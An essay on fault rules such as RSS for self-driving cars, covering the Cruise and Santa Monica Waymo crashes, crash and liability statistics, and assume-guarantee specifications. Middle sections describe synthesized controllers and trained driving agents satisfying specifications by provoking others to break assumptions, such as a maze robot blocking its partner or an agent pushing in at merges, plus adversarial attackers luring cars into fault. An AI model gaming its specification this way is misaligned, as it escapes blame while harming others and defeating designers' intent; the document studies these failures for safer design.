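On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, according to *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record*, a news report from later that year, and California banned the company. Cruise said in a recall notice that November that its software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car, and had tried to pull out of traffic instead of staying still.

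No bound that allows normal driving would cover a person being thrown in from the next lane. The human driver exceeded the bounds, and if the Cruise car couldn't have stopped in time, it was not at fault for the first impact.

It is harder to apply a fault rule to what happened next. RSS specifies how to avoid collisions but gives little guidance on what a car should do just after one. One could stretch it to cover this case, since it allows a car to set off only when the situation is not dangerous, and having a person under the car is dangerous. But the software had not detected that she was there, and RSS leaves perception errors to a separate statistical target. A rule written in advance might have required the car to pull over, because pulling over is sensible after a minor collision.

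A duty that made no assumptions about other people would have helped more. For example, it could have required the car to stay still after any impact until someone had established what it had hit. In San Francisco, the avoidable part of the harm came after the human driver had exceeded the assumed bounds.

### Santa Monica, 2026

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The girl got out of a car waiting in a queue at a stop sign and crossed quickly in front of that car and behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was going 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The girl reported minor injuries.

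Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the child "suddenly entered the roadway" and that its car braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14. The police said that she had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard (Axios, *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, 2026).

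Waymo's comparison starts when the girl comes into view and seems to take the car's speed of 17 mph as given. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, wants to know whether the car should have been going that fast before she appeared. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had used "appropriate caution", given that it was near a school at drop-off time with children around.

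A small difference in speed would probably have been enough. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the car slowed steadily from 17 mph to 6, then over the same distance it could have stopped completely from

$$\sqrt{17^2-6^2}\approx 16\text{ mph}.$$

At 15 mph, the limit that had just ended, it would probably have stopped before reaching the girl if she had appeared the same distance ahead.

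Whether the car was at fault depends on the version of the rules. Under the original RSS paper, a driver may assume that a hidden pedestrian will not run out, so the car is blameless. Mobileye's later test requires the car's average speed between the child's appearance and the collision to be lower than the child's. Slowing steadily from 17 mph to 6 mph gives an average of 11.5 mph, nearly twice the running speed of the child in Mobileye's example, so the car probably fails the test.

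The details also affect how foreseeable the girl's appearance was. NHTSA's opening document mentions double-parked cars, while the NTSB, which had video, describes five cars queuing at a stop sign. Children are quite likely to get out of cars queuing outside a school at 8:30 in the morning.

NHTSA followed up with written questions, which Waymo lists in its reply. They include how the company maps school zones, how it decides what speed limit applies there, and how its cars detect children and groups of children. In March the NTSB was still investigating the cause.

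In June, Waymo (2026) announced a new model of a careful and competent driver, developed with the Delft University of Technology. An earlier Waymo model focused on when a human would react to a threat. The new one can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. Simulating that driver on the Santa Monica street would come much closer to answering NHTSA's question than the 14 mph figure does. Waymo would then set the standard for its own car, but it has released the research code under an academic license, so others can check how the model behaves.

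### Counting every crash

Individual crashes don't show how often a fleet is involved in harm. Waymo publishes a count of its cars' crashes regardless of fault. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and the company compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
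|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| With any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| *Injury crashes of these types:* | | | |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much being blameless reduces crashes by itself. A car that never hit the car ahead, but was hit from behind as often as any other car, would have half as many rear-end crashes as an average car, because each rear-end crash between two cars has one car in front and one behind. Waymo's cars had 48% fewer, which is about what one would expect if they hardly ever hit anyone from behind and can do little about being hit. The match may be a coincidence, because the totals do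 not separate crashes in which the Waymo car was in front from those in which it was behind.

If one of the two drivers is at fault in each intersection crash, the same reasoning predicts about half as many of these crashes. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer, so they seem to avoid most of the intersection crashes that other people's mistakes would have caused. A guarantee that covers only the car's own mistakes wouldn't explain that, though the RSS rule that right of way is given, not taken, might explain some of it.

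A count of all crashes includes many that the driverless car could not have prevented. In July 2026 a human driver in Miami Beach made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo car. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's report to NHTSA, which classes the incident as a Waymo crash with serious injuries.

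The count also leaves out some crashes that a driverless car might have caused. Waymo includes only crashes in which something touched its car, because police records of human crashes work the same way. If a Waymo car swerved and two other cars collided as a result, the comparison would omit the crash. RSS has the same gap in the example of the red car that swerves away from a stopped one.

People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. That estimate may be wrong for particular cities. The 271 million miles also cover several years, during which the software changed. They are less than 1% of the thirty billion miles that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated would be needed to prove a thousandfold improvement in fatal accidents, but they are enough to support the more modest claim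 of a large drop in injuries.

Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, the rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

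### Counting liability claims

Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault. A liability claim is a demand that one party pay for harm to another, and it normally succeeds only if that party is legally responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers over about 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The bodily injury figure is based on only two claims against Waymo, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

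At the injury rate in Waymo's more recent figures, its cars would have had about 17 injury crashes over that distance. If so, most of the people who were hurt had no claim against Waymo, or didn't make one. Claims are a good measure of what a fleet will cost its insurer, but they leave out most of the harm from crashes involving the fleet. This probably explains why Waymo's reduction in claims (92%) is larger than its reduction in injury crashes (82%), although the two comparisons use different periods and benchmarks.

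Liability is also an imperfect measure of fault. Companies can settle a weak claim to avoid publicity, and injured people can decide that suing isn't worth the trouble. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the IIHS finds Waymo's crash data promising but narrow. NAMIC, a US insurers' trade association, wants credible figures on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently.

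Counting crashes and claims misses breaches that hurt nobody. Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025 and reported no collisions. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the agency began examining whether the fix had worked in November 2026, since most of the reported incidents came after it. The cars were at fault by any ordinary standard, but they would have had a perfect record on both measures. With a fault rule, an investigator can detect such a breach before a child is hurt.

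### How people judge a blameless car

The public may still hold an agent's manufacturer liable when the agent is not at fault. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which people judged accidents involving a vehicle that was not at fault. When that vehicle was driverless, participants paid more attention to it and were more likely to think about how it could have avoided the accident or reduced the damage. As a result, they held its manufacturer more liable than they held a human driver, or the manufacturer of a human-driven car, in the same position.

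The participants were judging descriptions of accidents, and a jury that hears evidence and legal instructions might decide differently. But they judged blame much as the causal definitions do, by what difference another action would have made. This is partly fair to driverless cars, because they can often do things that a person can't, as Waymo's car did when it braked to 6 mph, and so they have more ways to prevent an accident. A proof of blamelessness may therefore not protect a developer from lawsuits or a public backlash.

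### Mobileye's reply

Soon after RSS appeared, Mobileye's chief executive answered this kind of criticism in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017). He said it was a misunderstanding that RSS exists to make manufacturers immune to liability, and wrote that human judgment "includes avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". He pointed to the right-of-way rule, and added that a car may even break traffic law to avoid a collision, for example by crossing a solid line, as long as it doesn't cause another.

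This is a reasonable answer to the objection that a car following RSS would drive into anyone who broke the rules. In the Tempe case, RSS would have required the car to brake. It is less helpful in the Santa Monica case, where the important choice was how fast to drive before there was anyone to avoid, or in the San Francisco case, where the collision had already happened.

RSS also forbids a car from avoiding one collision by causing a less severe one. A car could not swerve into an empty parked car to save a pedestrian, and it would be blameless if the pedestrian died. Shashua defends the ban by arguing that judgments of severity are subjective and can miss something critical, such as a baby in the back seat of the other car. He adds that if society wanted to allow such collisions, the model could assign responsibility for the whole chain of events to whoever started it.

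Shashua then challenges critics to find an accident where RSS and common sense disagree about who is to blame, and says that Mobileye found none in NHTSA's list of typical crashes. Mobileye's example of a car pulling out of a side road comes close, since the company concedes that people would often blame a driver whom RSS clears. More importantly, the challenge tests whether RSS assigns blame correctly, and many people could still be injured under a rule that matched everyone's opinion about blame.

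### The 99% estimate

Mobileye's stronger argument is that accidents would nearly disappear if everyone followed the rules. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) proposed putting RSS into ordinary cars as a driver aid. Current emergency braking acts when the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed, falls to a second or two. So if two cars are traveling at almost the same speed, even a gap of 3 cm at 36 km/h counts as safe. The proposed system would brake gently as soon as the gap became shorter than an RSS safe distance.

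Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a study in which cars with emergency braking and collision warnings had 64% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries. They estimate that their system, using existing sensors, would eliminate about 99% of rear-end crashes. They expect it to eliminate at least 99% of all car accidents if the car has cameras all around it and a detailed map.

The estimate assumes that every car complies except when brakes, sensors or software fail, and that such failures affect less than 1% of dangerous situations. Universal compliance is a strong assumption, especially because the proposal lets drivers switch the system off. The system also can't make pedestrians comply, so the girl in Santa Monica could still have run into the road even if every car there had been equipped with it.

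The 1% is an assumption too, and the conclusion also requires the system's failures to be spread evenly across dangerous situations. Suppose drivers get into 100,000 dangerous situations, 100 of which would end in a crash without the system, and the system fails in 1,000 of the 100,000. If the failures are spread evenly, they affect one of the 100 crashes, and the system prevents the other 99. But sensors and people both tend to perform worse in conditions such as fog, darkness and glare. If the system fails in 50 of the 100 situations that would end in a crash, those 50 crashes still happen, even though it fails in only 1% of dangerous situations.

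## Can an agent stay blameless by making others break the assumptions?

An agent that only has to satisfy a conditional specification can do so by making the assumption false. For example, the courier who must deliver a parcel if the customer is at home between nine and noon could phone at nine with a false emergency. Once the customer rushed out, the courier would have no duty to deliver.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided no player is injured during the match. The coach can keep this promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

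This matters in practice because engineers use software to build controllers directly from specifications, a process called reactive synthesis. The software looks for any behavior that makes $A \Rightarrow G$ true, and the formula doesn't favor the behavior the designer intended.

The plain form $A \Rightarrow G$ is still standard. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, define a valid implementation of a contract as one that satisfies it, and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses the same form for language-model agents. One of Narter and colleagues' examples is an emergency-braking controller that guarantees to command a stop when an obstacle is within 10 m. One of its assumptions is that the road ahead becomes clear again and again. Read literally, the contract could be satisfied by a car that crashes into a parked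 truck and stays there, because the road ahead would never be clear again and the assumption would be false. Their model treats the distance to the obstacle as an outside input, so the controller can't exploit this within the model, but a real car's driving affects that distance.

### Four possible outcomes

Each side can keep or break its part of a conditional specification, so there are four possible outcomes. Bloem and colleagues score these outcomes in several ways, and the table applies three of their scorings to the coach. Only the order of the numbers within a column matters.

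| Outcome | Plain form | Extra credit for the guarantee | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injury, team wins | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| No injury, team loses | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Injury, team wins | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Injury, team loses | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the plain form, losing with an injured player scores the same as winning. Extra credit for the guarantee gives the coach a reason to try to win, but a coach who is about to lose can still raise the score from 0 to 1 by injuring a player. Under the cooperative scoring, the same injury lowers the score from 0.25 to 0, so the coach has no reason to cause it.

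### A system that grants nothing

Bloem and colleagues also give an example in which a system forces its user to break the assumption. The user sends requests and the system grants them. The assumption is that the user will keep making requests forever, but will never repeat a request before receiving a grant. The guarantee is that the system will grant each request at the next time step. In symbols, the two parts of the assumption are

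$$\mathsf{GF}\,r \quad\text{and}\quad \mathsf{G}\big(r \to \mathsf{X}(\neg r\ \mathsf{W}\ g)\big),$$

and the guarantee is

$$\mathsf{G}(r \to \mathsf{X}\,g),$$

where

- $r$ means that the user makes a request, and $g$ that the system gives a grant;
- $\mathsf{G}$ means "always", $\mathsf{F}$ "eventually" and $\mathsf{X}$ "at the next step", so $\mathsf{GF}\,r$ means that requests never stop coming for good;
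- $\neg r\ \mathsf{W}\ g$ means that there is no request until there is a grant, or no request ever if there is never a grant.

Suppose the system never grants anything. After the first request, the user can either ask again, which breaks the rule against repeating a request, or wait for a grant that never comes, which breaks the rule that requests must keep coming. The assumption is false either way, so the system satisfies its specification without doing its job. Under the contract rule for blame, the user would be at fault.

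### Four goals

Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a good system:

- **Be correct.** Meet the guarantee whenever the assumption holds.
- **Don't be lazy.** Meet the guarantee as well as possible even when the assumption fails.
- **Never give up.** If no strategy can ensure the guarantee in the worst case, try anyway, because the worst case may not happen.
- **Cooperate.** Allow others to meet the assumption, and help them if possible.

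The plain form meets only the first. Suppose a flight control system must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 101 arrive, the plain form lets it serve none of them. A system that wasn't lazy would respond a little more slowly, or turn one plane away. It might even handle all 101 on time unless they all declared an emergency at once, so it shouldn't stop serving them just because that could happen.

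Each of the following repairs meets some of these goals. Bloem and colleagues reviewed about ten approaches and found none that met all four.

### Keeping the guarantee until the assumption fails

One repair requires the system to keep its guarantee at least until someone else has broken the assumption. The system that grants nothing fails this requirement because it misses its deadline one step after the first request, when the user has done nothing wrong. The car that hits the parked truck also fails, because it should have stopped while everyone else was still complying.

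This repair takes little extra work, and a common and efficient type of synthesis already includes it. But it works only if any breach of the system's promise happens at a definite moment. If the system promises to grant each request "eventually" instead of at the next step, it can delay forever without breaking the promise at any particular moment. The coach also escapes blame, because nobody can say that the coach has failed to win until the match is over, and by then a player is injured.

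Designers can often solve this by adding a deadline. The duties in RSS already have one, since a driver who must brake has to start within the response time.

### Leaving others able to comply

The second approach forbids the system from ever preventing others from meeting the assumption. Bloem and colleagues also describe a weaker version, which allows the system to prevent them only if every system that met the guarantee would have had to do the same.

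A designer can check whether the problem can arise by asking whether the user can meet the assumption whatever the system does. If so, no system can make the assumption false. The assumption about requests fails this check because the user needs grants to meet it. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong because it rules out many assumptions that designers would want to make.

*Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) studies assumptions that pass the check, and its examples suggest how to rewrite the ones that don't. The designer could assume that the user will keep making requests *as long as the system eventually grants each one*. In symbols, this replaces $\mathsf{GF}\,r$ with

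$$\mathsf{G}(r \to \mathsf{F}\,g) \to \mathsf{GF}\,r$$

A user who waits forever for a grant has now met the assumption, so the system that grants nothing is at fault.

However, the designer has to find the right condition for every assumption. For the coach, the condition would be that no player gets injured *except by the coach's doing*. Someone then has to decide which injuries the coach caused, so the method now depends on judgments about causation, which it had avoided.

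It takes less work to look for problems before building the system. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes software that finds the positions from which a system could break the assumptions. The designer then has to judge whether each position is a real problem.

### Tolerating some violations

A designer can also require a system to keep its guarantee despite a limited number of violations, for instance as long as others break the assumption at most $k$ times between long periods of good behavior. Other methods require the system's failure to be in proportion to the violation, so that a small violation by others causes only a small failure.

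Without such tolerance, one broken assumption can end all service. Bloem and colleagues describe a system that receives two kinds of request, must never grant both at once, and assumes that users will never make both at once. If users do so even once, the plain form lets the system ignore every later request. A tolerant system would refuse one of the two and continue operating.

A designer who wants this has to define how serious each violation is. Counting the time steps in which someone breaks a rule works for bounds such as a speed limit, but not for a promise to do something eventually. Existing methods also plan for the worst case, so the system may do less than it could when others are more helpful.

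Tolerance doesn't stop a system from provoking violations, however. A coach who had to win even with one injured player could injure two.

### Two robots in a maze

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) address provocation directly in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*. In their example, two robots share a maze with three columns and two rows, and they can move between the rows only through the middle column. Robot 1 must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. It assumes that robot 2 will keep visiting the other two corners, and so will never block the middle permanently.

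An existing synthesis program, slugs, found a way for robot 1 to avoid its task. Robot 1 waits until robot 2 has gone up, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. If robot 2 doesn't set off immediately, robot 1 parks in the middle instead. In both cases robot 2 can no longer visit both of its corners, which makes the assumption false, so robot 1 has satisfied its specification.

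Majumdar and colleagues also require that robot 2 still has some way to complete its rounds, whatever has happened so far. Their method then finds the sensible strategy, in which robot 1 waits for robot 2 to pass before going through.

They compared the methods on five mazes. The usual method produced a blocking strategy every time. The number of states shows how complicated each strategy is.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Usual method | New method |
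|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 states, under 1 s | 2,144 states, 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Much of the difference in size arises because blocking is simpler than doing the job. Majumdar and colleagues made it impossible for robot 1 to block robot 2 by letting robot 2 move faster and jump over it. In the 3 × 20 maze, the usual method then needed 3,926 states and the new method needed 6,000, but the new method still took over four times as long.

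The method has two limits besides computing time. It protects only assumptions that something will keep happening, so it wouldn't stop a car from making another driver exceed a braking bound. It also requires only that some path remain open, which the other agent may be unable to use. If robot 2 had to return to the lower left corner to recharge before going on, robot 1 could be blocking its way.

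An investigator also can't tell from a single run whether a system meets the requirement. If robot 2 never reaches its corner, the record doesn't show whether robot 1 would have let it through.

### What RSS already prevents

RSS has versions of several of these repairs. Its bounds apply to everyone, so a car that assumes others won't brake harder than 8 m/s² must not brake harder than that itself. The duties also never conflict, so a compliant car always leaves the drivers around it some way to comply.

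The duty to make an evasive maneuver requires a driver to keep trying to avoid a collision after someone else has broken the rules. The driver must try even a maneuver that could fail if the other party does something worse. But the duty lapses if no maneuver would avoid the collision, so the driver may then give up.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also forbid drivers from causing certain unreasonable situations. For example, a driver can't race toward a blind junction and then blame someone who pulled out assuming nobody would be going that fast. The formal ban covers only situations that result from unreasonable speed, so it doesn't cover the red car that swerves away from a stopped one.

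RSS has no rule against making violations more likely. Suppose a self-driving car does 30 mph on a two-way country road where the limit is 60. Drivers queue behind it and grow impatient, and one overtakes when an oncoming car is too near. Under RSS, the overtaking driver is at fault and the slow car is blameless. The slow car would also pass a test like that of Majumdar and colleagues, because the overtaking driver could have stayed behind it. Both approaches ensure that others are able to comply, without accounting for how likely they are to do so.

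Causal definitions of blame do account for this, since the slow car raised the chance of a crash. The draft UN rules' clause against unreasonable disruption of traffic might also cover it.

### Last clear chance

Courts faced a similar loophole. Under an old rule of English and American law, people whose own carelessness had contributed to an accident could recover no damages. A driver could therefore see someone in the wrong place, fail to stop and owe nothing. The doctrine of last clear chance closed this loophole by holding defendants liable if they had the final opportunity to avoid the harm and carelessly missed it. The doctrine is usually traced to *Davies v Mann* (1842), in which a wagon ran over a donkey that its owner had left on a highway with its front feet tied. The owner won, even though he shouldn't have left the donkey there, because the wagon's driver could have avoided it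 by taking proper care.

Like the last clear chance doctrine, the evasive duty in RSS is based on the idea that someone else's mistake doesn't excuse a crash you can still prevent. But RSS holds both parties responsible, while the doctrine put the whole loss on one of them. Most American states now divide damages according to fault, so they have little need for the doctrine.

Last clear chance is a poor safeguard against provocation because it assigns fault to whoever had the last chance to avoid the crash, and provocation happens earlier. On the country road, the overtaking driver had that last chance. The doctrine can even reward recklessness, since a driver who speeds toward a junction until stopping is impossible leaves the last chance to everyone else. RSS handles this better because it evaluates both drivers' behavior from the moment the danger began.

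### Would a trained agent learn to do this?

The maze programs search systematically for a strategy. Many driving agents instead learn by reinforcement learning, trial and error with rewards and penalties. An agent penalized only for blame could learn to provoke others into violating the assumptions if this saved time, even if nobody intended it to.

Suppose an agent can merge onto a highway patiently or push in at exactly the safe distance. Pushing in saves four seconds, which is worth 4 points. One time in a thousand, it also startles the driver behind, who brakes harder than the bound allows and gets hit by the next car. The penalty for a crash is 10,000 points.

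| Penalty applies to | Average score for pushing in |
|---|---|
| Crashes in which the agent is at fault | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Crashes that the agent helped to cause | 4 − 10 = −6 |

The agent learns to push in under the first penalty and to wait under the second. Penalizing the agent whenever its own car is in a crash wouldn't help, because the other two cars collide with each other. The agent will learn this only if the drivers it trains with react to it and sometimes exceed the bounds. If the simulator just replays recorded traffic, the agent can't provoke anyone, and the problem may appear only on the road.

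Some experiments come close to testing this. *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (2021) trains attackers to cause another car to crash and penalizes them when they are to blame.

Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, consider a simulated self-driving car that enters a junction without the right of way. The other car is signaling a right turn but goes straight, and they collide. The self-driving car might have been driving reasonably or impatiently, or it might have been looking for chances to crash without committing any blatant traffic violation. All three explanations fit what it did. Judson and colleagues' software distinguishes them by analyzing the car's program to find out what it would have done in other circumstances:

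| Type of car | Could a different turn signal have made it wait? | Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car wasn't signaling? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Looking for a crash | No | Yes |

The last type waits in order to bait the other driver into crossing in front of it.

In both studies, the harmful agent's goal is a crash, so neither shows whether an ordinary driving agent would learn to provoke others just because it is penalized only when it is at fault. A direct test would train the same agent under each of the two penalties in the merging example and compare how often the drivers around it exceeded the bounds.

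*CARGO* (2026) trains cooperating cars with a causal measure of responsibility, which should be harder to evade. A car is responsible to the extent that its action raised the risk of very bad outcomes, compared with a safer way of driving. Startling another driver would therefore count against the car, regardless of who broke the rules. But the safer way of driving has to stay close to how the car already drives. If a car had learned to push in at every merge, it might be compared with one that pushes in slightly less, and its responsibility would look small.

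## What happens when another agent is hostile?

A hostile driver can attack a self-driving car by luring it into breaking the rules, exploiting its caution, or violating the bounds it assumes on other drivers' behavior. If the attacker stays within those bounds, the guarantee that the car will never be at fault should still hold, so any at-fault crash reveals a flaw in the car. Exploiting the car's caution delays it but doesn't make it unsafe. If the attacker violates the bounds, the car's assumption is false and the conditional specification guarantees nothing.

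### Luring a car into fault

Developers use simulated attackers to look for flaws before a real attacker finds them. But an attacker that looks for any crash, regardless of who is at fault, isn't much use. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) let a program control two pedestrians while two simulated cars approached a crosswalk. The program found 25 failures, and a pedestrian caused every one, typically by running at a car that had already stopped.

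In a simpler scene with one car and one pedestrian, a collision counted only if the car had already broken its RSS duties. In most of the collisions the program found under this rule, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

In *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020) trained a whole car to attack in this way. The victim drove on a simulated three-lane highway. Reinforcement learning had taught it to keep its distance, stay in its lane and drive as fast as the limit allowed, and a separate safety check could overrule its choices. The attacker started nearby and, at each step, chose whether to hold its speed, accelerate, brake or brake hard, and whether to change lanes. It could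 observe the cars around it and the victim's current action, but not the victim's software.

The attacker's reward depended on who was at fault for a crash and whether that driver had tried to avoid it, by braking hard or abandoning a lane change:

| Who was at fault | Didn't try to avoid the crash | Tried to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | +1 | +0.5 |
| Another car | −1 | −0.5 |

The rewards were slightly different when two cars moved into the same lane from opposite sides, because both drivers are then partly at fault. The victim could crash into any car, not just the attacker. The attacker lost 0.05 points at each step, which encouraged it to cause a crash quickly.

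Zhang and colleagues then ran the victim for a million episodes with the trained attacker and a million without it. The table shows the crashes they blamed on the victim when the simulation had 10 other cars.

| Type of crash | No attacker | One attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Victim runs into the car ahead | 5 | 425 |
| Victim changes lanes into another car | 46 | 234 |
| Victim and another car move into the same lane | 0 | 513 |
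| Total | 51 | 1,172 |

The total rose from 69 to 755 with 15 other cars and from 45 to 677 with 20. With 10 cars, the victim caused a crash about once in 20,000 episodes in ordinary traffic and about once in 850 when the attacker was present.

Zhang and colleagues assigned fault by looking only at the last step before impact, so some of these crashes wouldn't be the victim's fault under the full RSS rules. They blamed the car behind if both cars were in the same lane at that point. An attacker could cut in much too close, get hit a moment later and collect its reward, although RSS would blame it for cutting in recklessly. RSS would also blame both drivers for many of the 513 crashes in which two cars moved sideways toward each other.

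The victim's training may explain part of the result. Its penalty for a crash was the same whoever was at fault. In one episode it had to choose between hitting the car ahead and being hit from behind, and it hit the car ahead. A victim penalized only for its own faults would have let the other car hit it, which would have improved its score without preventing a crash.

### Comparing the car with a careful driver

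In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) judge the tested car against a careful and competent driver. Their system, CARS, first learns to imitate real traffic and then to steer a nearby car into the tested one. After a collision, it replays the scene, replacing the tested car with a model driver that follows the same path but decides for itself when to brake. If the model driver avoids the collision, Xiao and colleagues attribute the crash to the tested car.

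Their main model driver, from UN Regulation 157, takes 0.75 s to react and brakes at up to 6 m/s². They repeated the check with a Japanese model driver and with RSS. The table shows the share of collisions that each model would have avoided.

| Traffic data | UN model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (city streets) | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| AD4CHE (Chinese highways) | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
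| RounD (German roundabouts) | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

CARS trained only on the city data, so the other two rows show whether its attacks carry over to new kinds of road. The rates are lowest at roundabouts, partly because the model drivers can brake but not steer. In the city, 73.8% of the collisions were avoidable for all three model drivers and 2.2% for none of them. When Xiao and colleagues applied the UN check to three other attack generators, only 7% to 45% of the collisions were avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to write crash scenarios, reports that 40% to 84% of its collisions were avoidable, depending on the setup. Its test is simpler because it checks only whether the car had room to stop or move aside.

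These percentages measure what share of the collisions are worth an engineer's time, not how often the tested car crashes. The replay also keeps the attacker on its original path, whereas a real attacker would see the other driver brake and try again. CARS checks whether the attacker's movements are physically plausible but not whether they are lawful, so a crash it attributes to the tested car may also be the attacker's fault.

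Tests like these show how much a car's good record in ordinary traffic depended on other drivers not looking for its weaknesses. A crash rate averages over the situations that ordinary drivers happen to create, while a guarantee has to cover everything they could do within the bounds. One at-fault crash against an attacker who stayed within those bounds disproves the guarantee, but failing to find such a crash doesn't prove it, because a better attacker might succeed.

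### Taking advantage of caution

Pedestrians often let cars go first even where pedestrians have priority, because the driver might be drunk or not looking. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyze what happens when the driver is a computer. It models the encounter as a game of "chicken", in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A car that always yields to pedestrians loses every time. Millard-Ball explains in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians could then cross "with impunity", provided the car can see them and has room to stop.

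Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 point by stepping out immediately instead of waiting, and loses a million points if hit. If one human driver in 10,000 fails to stop, the average loss from being hit is 100 points, so the pedestrian waits. If only one self-driving car in ten million fails to stop, the average loss is 0.1 points, so the pedestrian steps out.

In this situation the guarantee holds, so nobody is hurt and the car is never at fault, but the car may hardly move on a busy street. Millard-Ball expects that this disadvantage could slow the adoption of self-driving cars. This prediction is theoretical, but people have already exploited driverless cars' caution for other reasons. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilized driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

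This also makes it harder to set bounds by measurement. If pedestrians learn that cars always stop, they will step out more often than they did when the developer measured their behavior, so the old figures will be too low.

Insurance fraudsters exploit a different expectation, that the driver behind is to blame for a rear-end crash. In a common scheme, a fraudster pulls in front of another car, brakes hard and claims for injuries. A car that follows RSS shouldn't be at fault, because the fraudster can only cause a crash by cutting in too close or braking harder than the bound allows. The car's recordings would probably show this, but the developer would still need an insurer or court to look at them instead of automatically blaming the driver behind.

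### Assuming the worst

An attacker who is willing to crash can ignore any behavioral bound. Worst-case analysis therefore drops the bounds and assumes only that others obey the laws of physics. In the earlier example of a car following another at 30 m/s, this lengthened the safe distance from 111 to 168 m, which is inconvenient but possible.

Oncoming traffic is a much bigger problem. Suppose two cars approach each other at 30 m/s on a two-lane road, and the other driver might swerve across the center line at any moment. No amount of braking can prevent a determined driver from hitting the car, so the most it can promise is to be standing still when that happens. If it responds in 1 s and brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 4.75 s and 86 m to stop, and the oncoming car covers another 143 m in that time. It would therefore have to start braking whenever an oncoming car came within

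$$86 + 143 = 229\text{ m}$$

and wait until that car had passed. On most two-way roads, it would spend much of its time parked in the lane. Worst-case analysis buys protection with permissiveness, and here it costs nearly all of the car's freedom to act without even preventing the crash. It makes more sense where there are few other agents and stopping does no harm, such as in a warehouse aisle.

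### Limiting the number of attackers

Computer scientists instead assume a limit on how many agents are malicious, but not on what those agents do. They call this approach Byzantine fault tolerance, after a 1982 paper about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors. A Byzantine agent can, for example, lie, stay silent or tell different agents different things.

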